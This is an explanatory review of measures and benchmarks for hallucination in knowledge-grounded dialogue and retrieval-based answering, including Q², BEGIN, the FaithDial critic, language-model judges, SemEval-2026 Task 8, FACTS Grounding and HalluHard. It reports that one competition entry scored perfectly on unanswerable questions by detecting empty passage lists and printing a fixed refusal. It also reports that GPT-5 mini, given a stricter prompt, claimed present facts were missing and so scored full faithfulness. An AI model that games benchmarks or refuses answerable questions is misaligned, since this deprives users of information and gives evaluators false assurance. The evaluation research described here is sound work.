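Embedding measures compare meanings instead of spellings. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. "People" can therefore match "humans", but "very" may also match "slightly" quite well. BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART would generate one text given the other, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings of similarity.

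Q², the measure that Honovich and colleagues introduced, checks a reply by asking questions about it:

1. It picks out names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "coffee".
2. A language model writes questions that have each phrase as their answer, such as "What is very acidic?"
3. A second model answers each question from the reply. Q² drops the question if this answer differs from the original phrase, or if the question has "I" or "you" as its subject or contains "my" or "your".
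4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the snippet, or finds no answer there.
5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. In other cases, a classifier gives 1 if the snippet's answer entails the reply's and 0 if it contradicts it. If neither applies, the score is the word-overlap F1 of the two answers.
6. The average over all questions is the reply's score.

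The snippet doesn't describe anything as very acidic, so the first question should get no answer and score 0. Another possible question, "What does it have stimulating effects on?", has the answer "humans" in both texts and scores 1, so the average is 0.5. Honovich and colleagues treat scores of 0.5 or below as inconsistent, so the reply just fails. With one more matching answer, the average would be 0.67 and the reply would pass despite the same mistake. Q² can therefore miss partial hallucinations, as Dziri and colleagues suspect it did in their FaithDial evaluation.

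Q² is also designed to ignore personal remarks, so it discards any question about "I". Annotators count remarks such as "I absolutely love to surf" as hallucinations. Such remarks make up a large part of the hallucinations in the three dialogue datasets, so Q² and the annotators partly measure different things.

Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 600 WoW replies, half of them consistent with the snippet. It classified 77.3% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a classifier that judged each reply as a whole. Q² caught 87% of the inconsistent replies but also rejected about a third of the consistent ones. The researchers deliberately chose difficult inconsistent replies and left out consistent small talk, so its accuracy on ordinary output could differ.

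The whole-reply classifier in that comparison is an entailment classifier. It takes the snippet as a premise and the reply as a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A critic is a similar classifier trained on dialogue replies that people have labelled. A language-model judge receives the snippet, the reply and written instructions, and returns a label, often with a reason.

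### BEGIN's test of eight measures

In the BEGIN study, Dziri and colleagues tested F1, BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, Q² and entailment classifiers against human labels. They compared each reply with the knowledge snippet rather than the gold response, which may itself be unfaithful.

On all seven numerical measures, fully attributable replies tended to score highest, but the scores for the three labels overlapped. Generic replies had lower median scores than unattributable ones on the word-overlap and embedding measures, even though "I don't know" is usually better than an invented fact. Q² scores did not separate these two groups.

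The classifiers had to assign one of BEGIN's three labels. In the next table, F1 combines precision and recall for each label and is averaged across the labels. T5 and RoBERTa are the language models fine-tuned as classifiers.

| Training data | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, general sentence pairs | 34.6% | 36.4% |
| DNLI, sentence pairs from dialogue | 25.6% | 27.2% |
| AugWoW, synthetic replies based on WoW | 37.8% | 29.7% |
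| BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.9% | 41.1% |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.3% | 45.2% |

No classifier exceeded 46% on the test set, while individual annotators matched the majority label with over 95% precision. The team converted "neutral" to "generic", which may have contributed to the poor results for MNLI and DNLI. A reply that adds a fact the snippet neither confirms nor rules out is "neutral" under MNLI but "not attributable" under BEGIN, so a perfect MNLI classifier would mislabel many hallucinations.

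BEGIN-Adversarial avoids this problem because Dziri and colleagues built it for their three labels. For unattributable examples, they altered snippets and had a model reply to them, as in the InfoNCE training for FaithDial. They also negated human replies and paired conversations with replies on other topics. For attributable examples, they used human replies that had no first-person pronouns and took at least a quarter of their words from the snippet. This overlap requirement may have led the classifiers to associate shared words with support.

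The team then grouped replies by the average length of the passages they copied. On all seven numerical measures, unattributable replies that copied a lot scored higher on average than attributable paraphrases. The classifiers had a similar bias and recognized attributable replies much better when those replies copied the snippet. Q² was the only numerical measure that still clearly separated attributable from unattributable replies when little was copied. A developer who uses these scores to choose a model may therefore choose one that copies more without inventing less.

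### Comparing datasets by score

In BEGIN, replies labelled attributable scored almost the same as those labelled unattributable on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. WoW replies scored higher than replies from the other two datasets under every label. The average knowledge snippet has 27 words in WoW, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat, and length alone can produce a large difference in word overlap.

A reply of *r* words copied from a longer snippet of *s* words has an F1 of 2r/(r + s). For a 20-word reply, that is 0.85 with a WoW snippet of average length, 0.17 with one from CMU-DoG and 0.14 with one from TopicalChat. A WoW reply that takes five of its 20 words from the snippet scores 0.21, higher than a fully copied reply of the same length in either of the other datasets. A low average F1 on TopicalChat is therefore not evidence that a model hallucinates more there.

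F1 overlap with the snippet can be a misleading measure of faithfulness, as the FaithDial team's results for T5 models trained and tested on the same dataset show. F1 was 59.6 out of 100 on WoW, 6.6 on TopicalChat and 1.9 on CMU-DoG. The CMU-DoG model's score was about a thirtieth of the WoW model's, but human annotators found hallucinations in its replies only about 1.4 times as often.

Entailment classifiers have a different problem with length, because many can read only a limited amount of text. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) measured how this limit affects hallucination detection in summaries of long documents. A classifier that saw only the first 800 characters of each document had an AUC of 0.57, where AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random hallucinated text as more suspicious than a random faithful one, and 0.5 is chance. When they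 split the document into pieces and checked each summary sentence against every piece, the AUC rose to 0.68. The average TopicalChat snippet is probably about 1,600 characters long, so the same limit would hide about half of it.

Comparing models on one dataset is safer, because the snippets are the same for every model. The bias towards copying remains.

### The FaithDial critic

Dziri and colleagues trained the FaithDial critic on 34,000 snippet-reply pairs. The 14,000 negative examples were original WoW replies that workers labelled as hallucinations. The 20,000 positive examples were faithful WoW replies and the workers' rewrites. The critic, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, labelled 86.5% of its own test examples correctly, but only 71.6% of BEGIN's. If BEGIN's labels had the same mix as in its final version, a classifier that always answered "unfaithful" would have scored about 70%.

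The critic could do well on its training data by recognizing the rewriters' style, without checking whether the snippet supports the reply. Judging by the project's editing rates, about four fifths of the positive examples were rewrites, while every negative example was an original reply. Models trained on FaithDial learn the same style, so a critic that relied on it would be especially likely to miss their hallucinations.

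The next table compares the critic with human annotators on replies from T5 models. The critic judged the whole test set and the annotators judged 200 replies from each model.

| Training data | Test data | Flagged by critic | Hallucinated, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | FaithDial | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| FaithDial | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| FaithDial, with InfoNCE | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% |
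| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5% | 68.4% |
| FaithDial | CMU-DoG | 21.8% | 48.4% |
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| FaithDial | TopicalChat | 59.3% | 41.0% |

The critic missed about nine in ten of the InfoNCE model's hallucinations, even if everything it flagged was a real hallucination. Sampling error in the human figure is far too small to explain this. The critic also flagged far too many replies from the models trained and tested on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Generic replies may account for some of the excess, because the critic has no separate label for them.

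The critic correctly detected that training on FaithDial reduces hallucination, but it overestimated the reduction. On FaithDial's test conversations, T5's hallucination rate fell by about 90% according to the critic and by a little under 60% according to human annotators. The critic was less accurate when comparing datasets. For the FaithDial-trained T5, the share of replies it flagged was 37 percentage points higher on TopicalChat than on CMU-DoG. The annotators found slightly fewer hallucinations on TopicalChat, though that difference could be due to chance.

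Ghaddar and colleagues also ran the critic on CHARP, whose questions come with a relevant and a distracting fact. The critic flagged 16.0% of the correct answers that annotators had written but only 0.6% of GODEL's replies to the hard questions, even though people judged just 13% of those replies to be proper answers.

This contrast combines two problems. Most of GODEL's bad replies restated the wrong part of the snippet, so they were faithful and the critic was right not to flag them. But it missed most of the roughly 8% that were unfaithful. It may have flagged some correct answers because they contain details from earlier in the conversation, which isn't part of its input. It probably flagged others because their wording differed too much from FaithDial's replies.

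Ghaddar and colleagues think the critic overstates hallucination in prompted chat models because it is too sensitive to wording and these models paraphrase more freely. On CHARP's hard questions, however, the critic flagged 16.3% of Mixtral's replies and 22.8% of ChatGPT's, while the human categories imply that about 27% and 34% were unfaithful. It may well flag good paraphrases, but here it must have missed more unfaithful replies than it wrongly flagged.

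### Newer detectors and wider tests

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether detection measures work beyond the data they were designed for. They compared six kinds of measure with human labels on BEGIN and with the labels in HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT was told to write plausible but wrong answers. They also applied the measures to the output of 37 language models on FaithDial and on a set of factual questions.

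The critic did well on BEGIN but worse than random guessing on HaluEval. BERTScore and a ready-made consistency measure called UniEval labelled every BEGIN reply based on CMU-DoG or TopicalChat as a hallucination. They failed to distinguish faithful replies from hallucinated ones, but their accuracy was fairly high because most of those replies are hallucinated. GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with the labels most consistently, and a combination of several measures came close.

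Faujdar and Kadvani's results help explain the failures on HaluEval. The benchmark's hallucinated dialogue replies tend to share more words with the source than its faithful ones, because ChatGPT wrote them to stay on topic. Faujdar and Kadvani therefore treated high overlap as a sign of hallucination, which gave ROUGE-L an AUC of 0.61. If high overlap were treated as a sign of faithfulness, as it usually is, the AUC would be 0.39, which is worse than chance. An entailment classifier reached 0.71, and combining it with embedding similarity raised this to 0.75. A measure that relies on wording can therefore score well on one benchmark and fail on another.

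Specialized detectors have improved since the FaithDial critic. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to label a claim as faithful or hallucinated and explain the decision. DeepSeek-V3.2 first wrote a label and an explanation for each training example. The researchers kept an example only if it passed three checks:

- The label was correct.
- The explanation made the untrained Llama more confident in the correct label.
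- The example helped Llama with at least half of a small, varied set of other cases.

They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a correct label, the required format, and an explanation that led an untrained copy of Llama to the correct label.

FaithLens averaged an F1 of 86.4% over 12 tests, compared with 86.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 56.3% for Llama before training. Judging 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, which makes it practical to check very large numbers of claims with FaithLens. However, none of the tests uses replies from knowledge-grounded dialogue, so the 86.4% is not an estimate of how well FaithLens would do on WoW, CMU-DoG or TopicalChat. Several tests cover answers based on retrieved documents, and the two that involve dialogue use summaries of interviews and meetings. Unlike a summary, a reply may contain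 opinions, questions and references to earlier turns as well as statements about its source.

### Language models as judges

In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested language-model judges on replies that people had already labelled. One method used a single prompt to ask whether the whole reply was faithful. The other, VISTA, first split the reply into claims, using the conversation to work out what they meant. It then checked each claim against the provided knowledge snippet and claims it had accepted from earlier turns, and failed the reply if any claim lacked support.

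In one Wizard of Wikipedia reply, the wizard claims to be an engineer who knows some accounting, and adds that modern accounting dates from 1494. VISTA splits this into three claims, and the reply fails because the knowledge snippet supports only the date. VISTA also labels each failed claim as personal, contradicted by the evidence, lacking evidence, or an admission of ignorance.

The table gives the share of replies that GPT-5 labelled correctly with each method. FADE consists of GPT-2 replies based on a knowledge graph.

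| Benchmark | Single prompt | VISTA |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| BEGIN | 70.0% | 87.2% |
| FaithDial | 64.7% | 79.5% |
| FADE | 59.5% | 63.4% |

The 64.7% on FaithDial is poor. FaithDial's annotators labelled 71.4% of the replies as hallucinated, so if the test sample had a similar mix, calling every reply hallucinated would have scored higher. The prompt may partly explain the low score, because its definition of hallucination mentions only factual claims, whereas FaithDial also counts personal ones. Accuracy also varied by judge. With the same single prompt, it ranged from 35.9% for Qwen 3 32B to 72.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored slightly lower with VISTA.

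With DeepSeek-V3, removing the worked examples from VISTA's prompts lowered accuracy on FaithDial from 81.7% to 70.2%. Removing the conversation from the claim-splitting step lowered accuracy to 77.2%. Removing the claims accepted from earlier turns made no difference, so the gains came mainly from interpreting each reply correctly.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the original labels. Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students relabel 227 replies claim by claim, and the students disagreed with the original label for 26.4% of them. In most of these cases, the students found unsupported content in a reply that the original annotators had accepted. VISTA with GPT-5 matched the new labels 92.5% of the time, but always answering "unsupported" would have matched them 83.3% of the time. The students also started from claims that a language model had extracted, which may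 have brought their labels closer to VISTA's.

Ghaddar and colleagues report much stronger agreement on CHARP, where GPT-4 Turbo and human annotators sorted replies into the same seven categories with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. But GPT-4 Turbo's prompt included the correct answer, so it could compare each reply with that answer instead of working out what the snippet supported. The Claude judge that Ali and colleagues used on FaithDial also received the gold response. A system that checks replies to real users has no such answer.

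Two studies suggest that judges can work well in other kinds of conversation. *TEA-Bench* (2026) tests emotional-support systems that look up information with tools. In a check of 150 replies, people confirmed 89% of the hallucinations the automatic detector had flagged, and overall agreement had a kappa of 0.70. Only one person judged each reply, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed. *SimXAI* (2026), which covers conversations that explain a model's predictions, reports about 90% agreement on whether replies were faithful to the tools' output. That figure is not corrected for chance, and it would be easy to reach if nearly all the replies were faithful.

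An LLM judge that agrees with people on one sample may agree less on the next. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a study of faithfulness outside dialogue, the researchers labelled 540 texts and used them to refine a judging prompt by testing it on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's agreement with their labels, measured by kappa, was 0.56 on those texts but only 0.35 on 108 new ones. Another model, Kimi, scored 0.71 on both. The researchers suspect that they had fitted the prompt too closely to DeepSeek's answers on the first sample.

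## Current language models given documents in conversation

General language models given documents in a prompt, without fine-tuning on WoW, CMU-DoG or TopicalChat, still add content that the documents do not support. In 2026 tests that supply the right passages, their faithfulness scores range from 0.47 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores depend heavily on the prompt and the judge, and one model scored 0.62 in one test and 0.86 in another. The tests cover question answering more than chat, so they do not show whether models have improved on the 2022 rates. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

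### MTRAG and SemEval-2026 Task 8

Most of this work concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and answers from the passages it finds. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) provides 110 human-made conversations of this kind, averaging 7.7 turns. The documents are Wikipedia articles, forum posts with financial advice, US government web pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation. Each user message, together with everything before it, forms one task, for a total of 842.

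Annotators made the conversations by questioning a live system built on Mixtral 8x7B. At every turn, they adjusted the passages the system had retrieved and then edited its answer, which needed repair 92% of the time. The finished answers had to be relevant, natural, complete and faithful "to the passages or earlier turns". This faithfulness requirement is looser than that of AIS or BEGIN, where only the supplied text can support a reply.

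A year later, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, published 666 harder tasks, each from a different conversation, and added documents from banks and telephone companies. They favoured four kinds of user message:

- questions that the documents do not answer;
- questions too vague to have one answer;
- questions that make sense only with the earlier turns;
- messages from users who did not understand or accept the previous answer.

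SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, used this material for its 2026 Task 8. ACL's *Call for Participation* scheduled the evaluation for January 2026. Task A tests search alone. In Task B, the organizers supply the passages that annotators marked as relevant, and the system only has to answer. In Task C, the system has to search and then answer.

Task B comes closest to the WoW set-up, because a failed search cannot cause an error. But the user is looking for information, and nobody asks the system to be fun or engaging. The passages are also up to 512 tokens each, much longer than WoW's single sentences.

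### Scores when the right passages are supplied

The faithfulness score in these tests comes from RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit. A language model splits each reply into claims and checks them against the passages, and the score is the share of claims that the passages support. The organizers then adjust the score for questions that the passages don't answer, giving full marks to replies of "I don't know".

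The next table combines results from MTRAG-UN with results from *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026), the paper by the team that won Task B. In both columns, the models received the reference passages.

| Replies from | MTRAG-UN (February 2026) | Task B, winning team's tests (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | | 0.90 |
| GLM-4.6 | | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 235B | | 0.87 |
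| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.65 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 | |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | |
| Human annotators | 0.85 | |

Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both columns, and its scores differ by 0.24. Bondarenko and colleagues refined their prompt to demand strict grounding and explicit refusals, and they used GPT-4o-mini as their only judge. Rosenthal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b, and their tasks covered two more domains. Any of these differences could have contributed, so the table cannot be used to rank a model in one column against a model in the other.

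The human answers scored only 0.85, although annotators had written or corrected them while looking at the passages. Some of the 0.15 shortfall may come from answers that used information from earlier turns, and some from mistakes by the judge. When Rosenthal and colleagues scored the same answers against passages from an automatic search, the score fell to 0.69. A model's score is therefore easier to interpret next to the human score from the same test. On MTRAG-UN, the best model scored 0.20 below the human answers.

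The winning system in Task B generated replies with seven models and had GPT-4o-mini pick the most faithful one. Its faithfulness score was 0.98 in the team's tests and 0.93 in the organizers' tests. The team's score was bound to be too high because the same judge selected the replies and scored them.

Other entries did much worse. Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, used GPT-4.1 and scored 0.60 for faithfulness in Task B, where the model was given the right passages, and 0.66 in Task C, where it used passages its own search had found. The lower score with the right passages is odd. Lupart and colleagues suggest the model may have left out parts of the supplied evidence, but that should make an answer less complete, not less faithful.

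A more likely explanation is that Task B supplies no passages for unanswerable questions, so nothing could support GPT-4.1's replies to them, whereas in Task C the model always had some text to stay close to. Consistent with this, adjusting for refusals lowered the Task C score from 0.80 to 0.66 but barely changed the Task B score (0.59 before, 0.60 after), as one would expect if the replies to unanswerable questions in Task B had already scored close to zero.

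The system in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) searches for short pieces of text and then gives the model the longer section around each one. It scored only 0.27 for faithfulness in Task C. On the competition's other judge-based measure, which rates answer quality, it scored 0.65, the same as Lupart and colleagues' system. Two systems can therefore receive the same quality score and still differ greatly in how far the passages support their answers.

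### Questions the passages do not answer

In early 2025, Katsis and colleagues had people evaluate nine models, all of which struggled with unanswerable questions. By February 2026, Rosenthal and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-V3 and the gpt-oss models handled such questions comparatively well, because they often responded that they had no specific information. Most other models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. This comparison measures similarity to the human answer, so it does not show how much the models invented.

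Vague questions remained hard for every model. The winning system in Task B had a combined score of 0.79 on answerable questions but 0.37 on vague ones. When a question mentions a fast-food chain without naming it, a model tends to assume a plausible chain and answer. That answer may be faithful to a passage about the wrong company.

Bondarenko and colleagues also found a serious flaw in the competition's unanswerable questions. Of the 507 tasks in the test, 97 were unanswerable, and all 97 came with an empty list of passages. A program could get a perfect score on them by checking for the empty list and printing a fixed refusal, as the winning team did. If a system averaged 0.80 on the other tasks, these refusals would raise its overall average to 0.84.

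In a real system, a search nearly always returns some text, so the model has to recognize when that text doesn't answer the question. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this with passages that did not contain the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately in 17 of 20 cases (85%) and the best of six small open models in 13 (65%). With so few examples, the gap could be due to chance.

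A model's response can also be faithful without indicating that the answer is missing. Lupart and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 mostly avoided unsupported information on unanswerable questions, although they had not designed their system to refuse. It could do this by giving related facts from the passages, much as T5 did after training on FaithDial.

### How refusal inflates a faithfulness score

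A system that refuses every question makes no unsupported claims, so it would get a perfect score on a measure that only counts such claims. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) reports something close to this in a commercial model.

In one study, researchers inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's novels, shortened to various lengths, and asked four models 30 questions about each text. Some questions were about a stated fact, some required an inference, and some tested whether the model would recognize that information was absent. In one prompt, the researchers asked for the most logical answer the text supported. In the other, they added an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" where appropriate, and ended with "Don't make it up."

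The table gives each model's results with the longest text it could accept. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary prompt and the second is for the stricter one.

| Model | Stated facts found | Correct inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 89%, 72% | 88%, 68% | 73%, 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99%, 97% | 92%, 94% | 84%, 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99%, 97% | 98%, 99% | 86%, 86% |
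| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 67% | 48%, 48% | 78%, 77% |

The stricter prompt raised GPT-5 mini's faithfulness by 17 points but lowered its score on facts that were in the text by the same amount. The model had started to claim that information was missing when it was there, which the faithfulness score alone did not show.

The result was most extreme when the researchers clustered the facts around the middle of the text. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5 mini found none of the facts and drew no correct inferences, yet scored 100% for faithfulness. Each figure is based on about ten questions, but the direction is clear. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this pattern "faithfulness masking" and recommend always reporting faithfulness together with the share of facts found.

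The trade-off is not inevitable. Across all text lengths, the stricter prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average faithfulness from 86.7% to 91.2% and lowered the average share of facts it found by less than one percentage point.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024), a benchmark of 1,719 requests, counts evasive replies as failures. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. A reply passes only if one judge finds that it addresses the request and another finds that the document supports every claim in it. If someone asks why revenue fell and the model replies that the company "faced challenges", the reply fails even though the document supports it.

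In the second version of the benchmark, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported these scores in December 2025, with margins of error of two to three points:

| Model | Grounded and responsive replies |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
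| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The ranking may partly reflect the choice of judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because both are among the top three and language models tend to favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores to reduce this bias.

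The scores are lower than in the first version, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), but the two versions used different judges for the same requests. Cheng and colleagues tested both generations of judge on 320 replies that people had rated, and their figures imply that people had found 68 of them ungrounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three original judges, flagged only 13. Of the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75 and GPT-5 flagged 115. The early scores were therefore probably too high, and the later ones may be somewhat too low.

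Each example in FACTS Grounding also has only one request and one reply, which is usually long, so the scores do not measure how a model handles earlier turns in a conversation.

### Citing sources in HalluHard

In all the tests so far except Task C, the models were given text chosen for them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) let the models find their own sources and required a citation for every factual claim. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model playing the user then asks two follow-up questions.

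The researchers' automatic judge extracts individual claims from a reply and searches for the cited source. It reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. On programming questions, where models rarely cite anything, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and fails the whole reply if it finds one.

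The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% across the four subjects. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search had a rate of 38.2%. Without search, the rates were 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues report two kinds of failure separately for the research questions: citing a source that is wrong or does not exist, and making a claim that the source does not support. In one of their examples, a model claims that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, includes questions about time-sensitive knowledge. It cites the real SimpleQA paper, but that paper emphasizes that the answers should not change over time.

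The two rates overlap because a claim with a wrong source usually fails on content as well. The last column of the table subtracts the wrong-source rate from the total to give the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

| Model | Wrong source | Unsupported content | All hallucinated claims | Right source, no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
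| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Search largely eliminated wrong sources for both models. It also halved how often Claude attached an unsupported claim to a real source, but hardly changed how often GPT-5.2 did so.

Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which exist mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from a search result. GPT-5.2 may often have seen only an abstract or a snippet and filled in the rest, so Claude did not necessarily read its sources more carefully. Such errors involve both poor access to the source and poor faithfulness.

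The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about sources and 87.9% of decisions about content. Two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions.

### Later turns

Katsis and colleagues found that models did worse in later turns of a conversation than at the start. In a full RAG system, failed searches could cause much of this drop. Their best search method found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions and 47% for later ones, even after a language model had rewritten each question to make sense on its own.

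Lupart and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's answers got worse as conversations got longer, even in Task B, which involves no search. But they left faithfulness out of that analysis because they assumed that length does not affect it. Their result therefore shows only that later answers were less like the human ones, possibly because GPT-4.1 gave incomplete answers or misinterpreted the question.

HalluHard has more direct evidence, though from only three turns. On the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared in later replies. The rate fell in programming, where conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to a single function or bug, which left less room for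 invention.

### Training knowledge and the supplied text

A language model given a passage usually has some knowledge of the topic from training. That knowledge can supplement the passage, as in the CHARP replies that added outside information. It can also override the passage, which probably explains why Mistral 7B often failed to answer correctly from passages that contradicted what it had learned.

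When the passage and the model's memory agree, a correct answer does not show which one the model used. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili therefore used fiction and made-up facts. They argue that in long-document tests built on real events, a model can get credit for reading something that was already in its memory. The same problem affects any test based on Wikipedia, including WoW.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, looked for unfaithfulness in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They gave small models news articles with questions about them, and had a larger model check every sentence of the reasoning against the article. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the article supported 67.4% of the answers but the entire reasoning in only 6% of cases.

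The 6% figure is strict because a single unsupported step, even an incidental one, makes the whole chain count as unsupported. When only the steps that mattered for the answer were counted, the reasoning was fully supported 39.1% of the time, still well below the rate for answers. Nie and colleagues infer that the model sometimes reached a supported answer through latent knowledge or a shortcut.

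To test whether the unsupported steps did any harm, they then had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps from cases where the final answer had been right. The small model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions. The researchers kept the most damaging of five candidate questions each time, so this rate overstates how often such a step would lead to an unfaithful answer in ordinary use. The result does show that the model had misunderstood the article in ways that were not visible in its first answer.

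The FACTS results do not show that models with more knowledge are less faithful to the supplied text. Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the same 15 models answer factual questions from memory, and those scores have a correlation of about 0.3 with the grounding scores. The correlation is positive but weak enough to be chance. If training knowledge routinely displaced the supplied text, one might expect a negative correlation. Memory can still mislead a model in particular replies, especially when the text is surprising.

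In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear all over the web, while detailed findings usually appear only in the full text. A model trained on the web could then memorize that a paper exists but guess what it found. This would explain why, without search, unsupported content was at least twice as common as wrong sources.

### Reasoning models and unreferenced detail

Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason at length before answering add details that their sources do not contain. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, tested this at ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to universities abroad. When asked which documents an applicant needs, an unfaithful model would list those in the reference text and add others that sounded plausible. Daitx and Amar found that reasoning models tended to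 be less faithful because they made such additions, with minor exceptions.

But their results are not entirely consistent, because on a second measure, which splits each answer into small segments, the reasoning versions of GPT were among the models with the fewest unsupported statements. The test also used the company's private data, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models allow a closer comparison because they share the same base, and R1 has extra training in reasoning. On MTRAG-UN, R1 scored 0.47 for faithfulness and V3 scored 0.63. Extra detail may not account for the whole gap, because V3 often responded that it had no information, which earns full marks on unanswerable questions.

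Reasoning does not by itself make a model unfaithful, and how its developers trained it probably matters more. In FACTS Grounding, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 9 and 16 points below GPT-4.1, which answers directly, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason and are near the top. The most faithful model on MTRAG-UN, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model too.

Fan and colleagues found that reasoning reduced hallucination in OpenAI's models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% with the most reasoning, although it did not fall steadily in between. The replies also became more detailed, with the number of distinct references rising from 647 to 920. For DeepSeek's models, reasoning made no real difference.

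Different scoring methods may explain part of the disagreement. HalluHard measures the share of claims that fail, so a long reply with one failed claim among many scores well. FACTS Grounding would fail that reply outright. A model that gives more detail could therefore score better on HalluHard and worse on FACTS Grounding.

### Comparisons with the 2022 rates

None of these tests shows that hallucination has fallen from 62% to 30%, because the two figures measure different things. The 62% is the share of human-written WoW replies with any unsupported content, while the 30% is mostly a share of individual claims. In HalluHard's check of its judge, ten replies contained about 120 claims, or about 12 each. If each of 12 claims had an independent 30% chance of failing, almost 99% of replies would contain at least one failure. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower, but still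 far above 30%.

The same problem arises in comparing Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.90 in Task B with BEGIN, where annotators found 23.5% of model replies fully attributable. The replies also differ in kind, since Task B's are answers to questions and BEGIN's come from casual conversation. In addition, Task B's score rewards refusals, while BEGIN gives them a separate "generic" label.

FACTS Grounding judges whole replies, as the 2022 studies did, but its replies are long answers about long documents. Longer replies are more likely to fail because a single unsupported claim fails the whole reply. If 5% of claims were unsupported, independently, a one-claim reply would fail 5% of the time and a ten-claim reply about 40% of the time. FACTS Grounding also fails replies that are faithful but evasive, which the earlier hallucination rates do not count.

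The labels also differ in what they can detect. The 2022 rates include personal stories and opinions, which an assistant told to answer a banking question from documents has little reason to produce. A lower rate in such a test could come entirely from the change of task.

A fair comparison would give a current model the original WoW conversations and snippets and have people label its replies with the 2022 categories. The closest test so far is the 2024 CHARP test of Mixtral and ChatGPT, but it deliberately includes distracting facts, so it is a poor guide to ordinary conversation.
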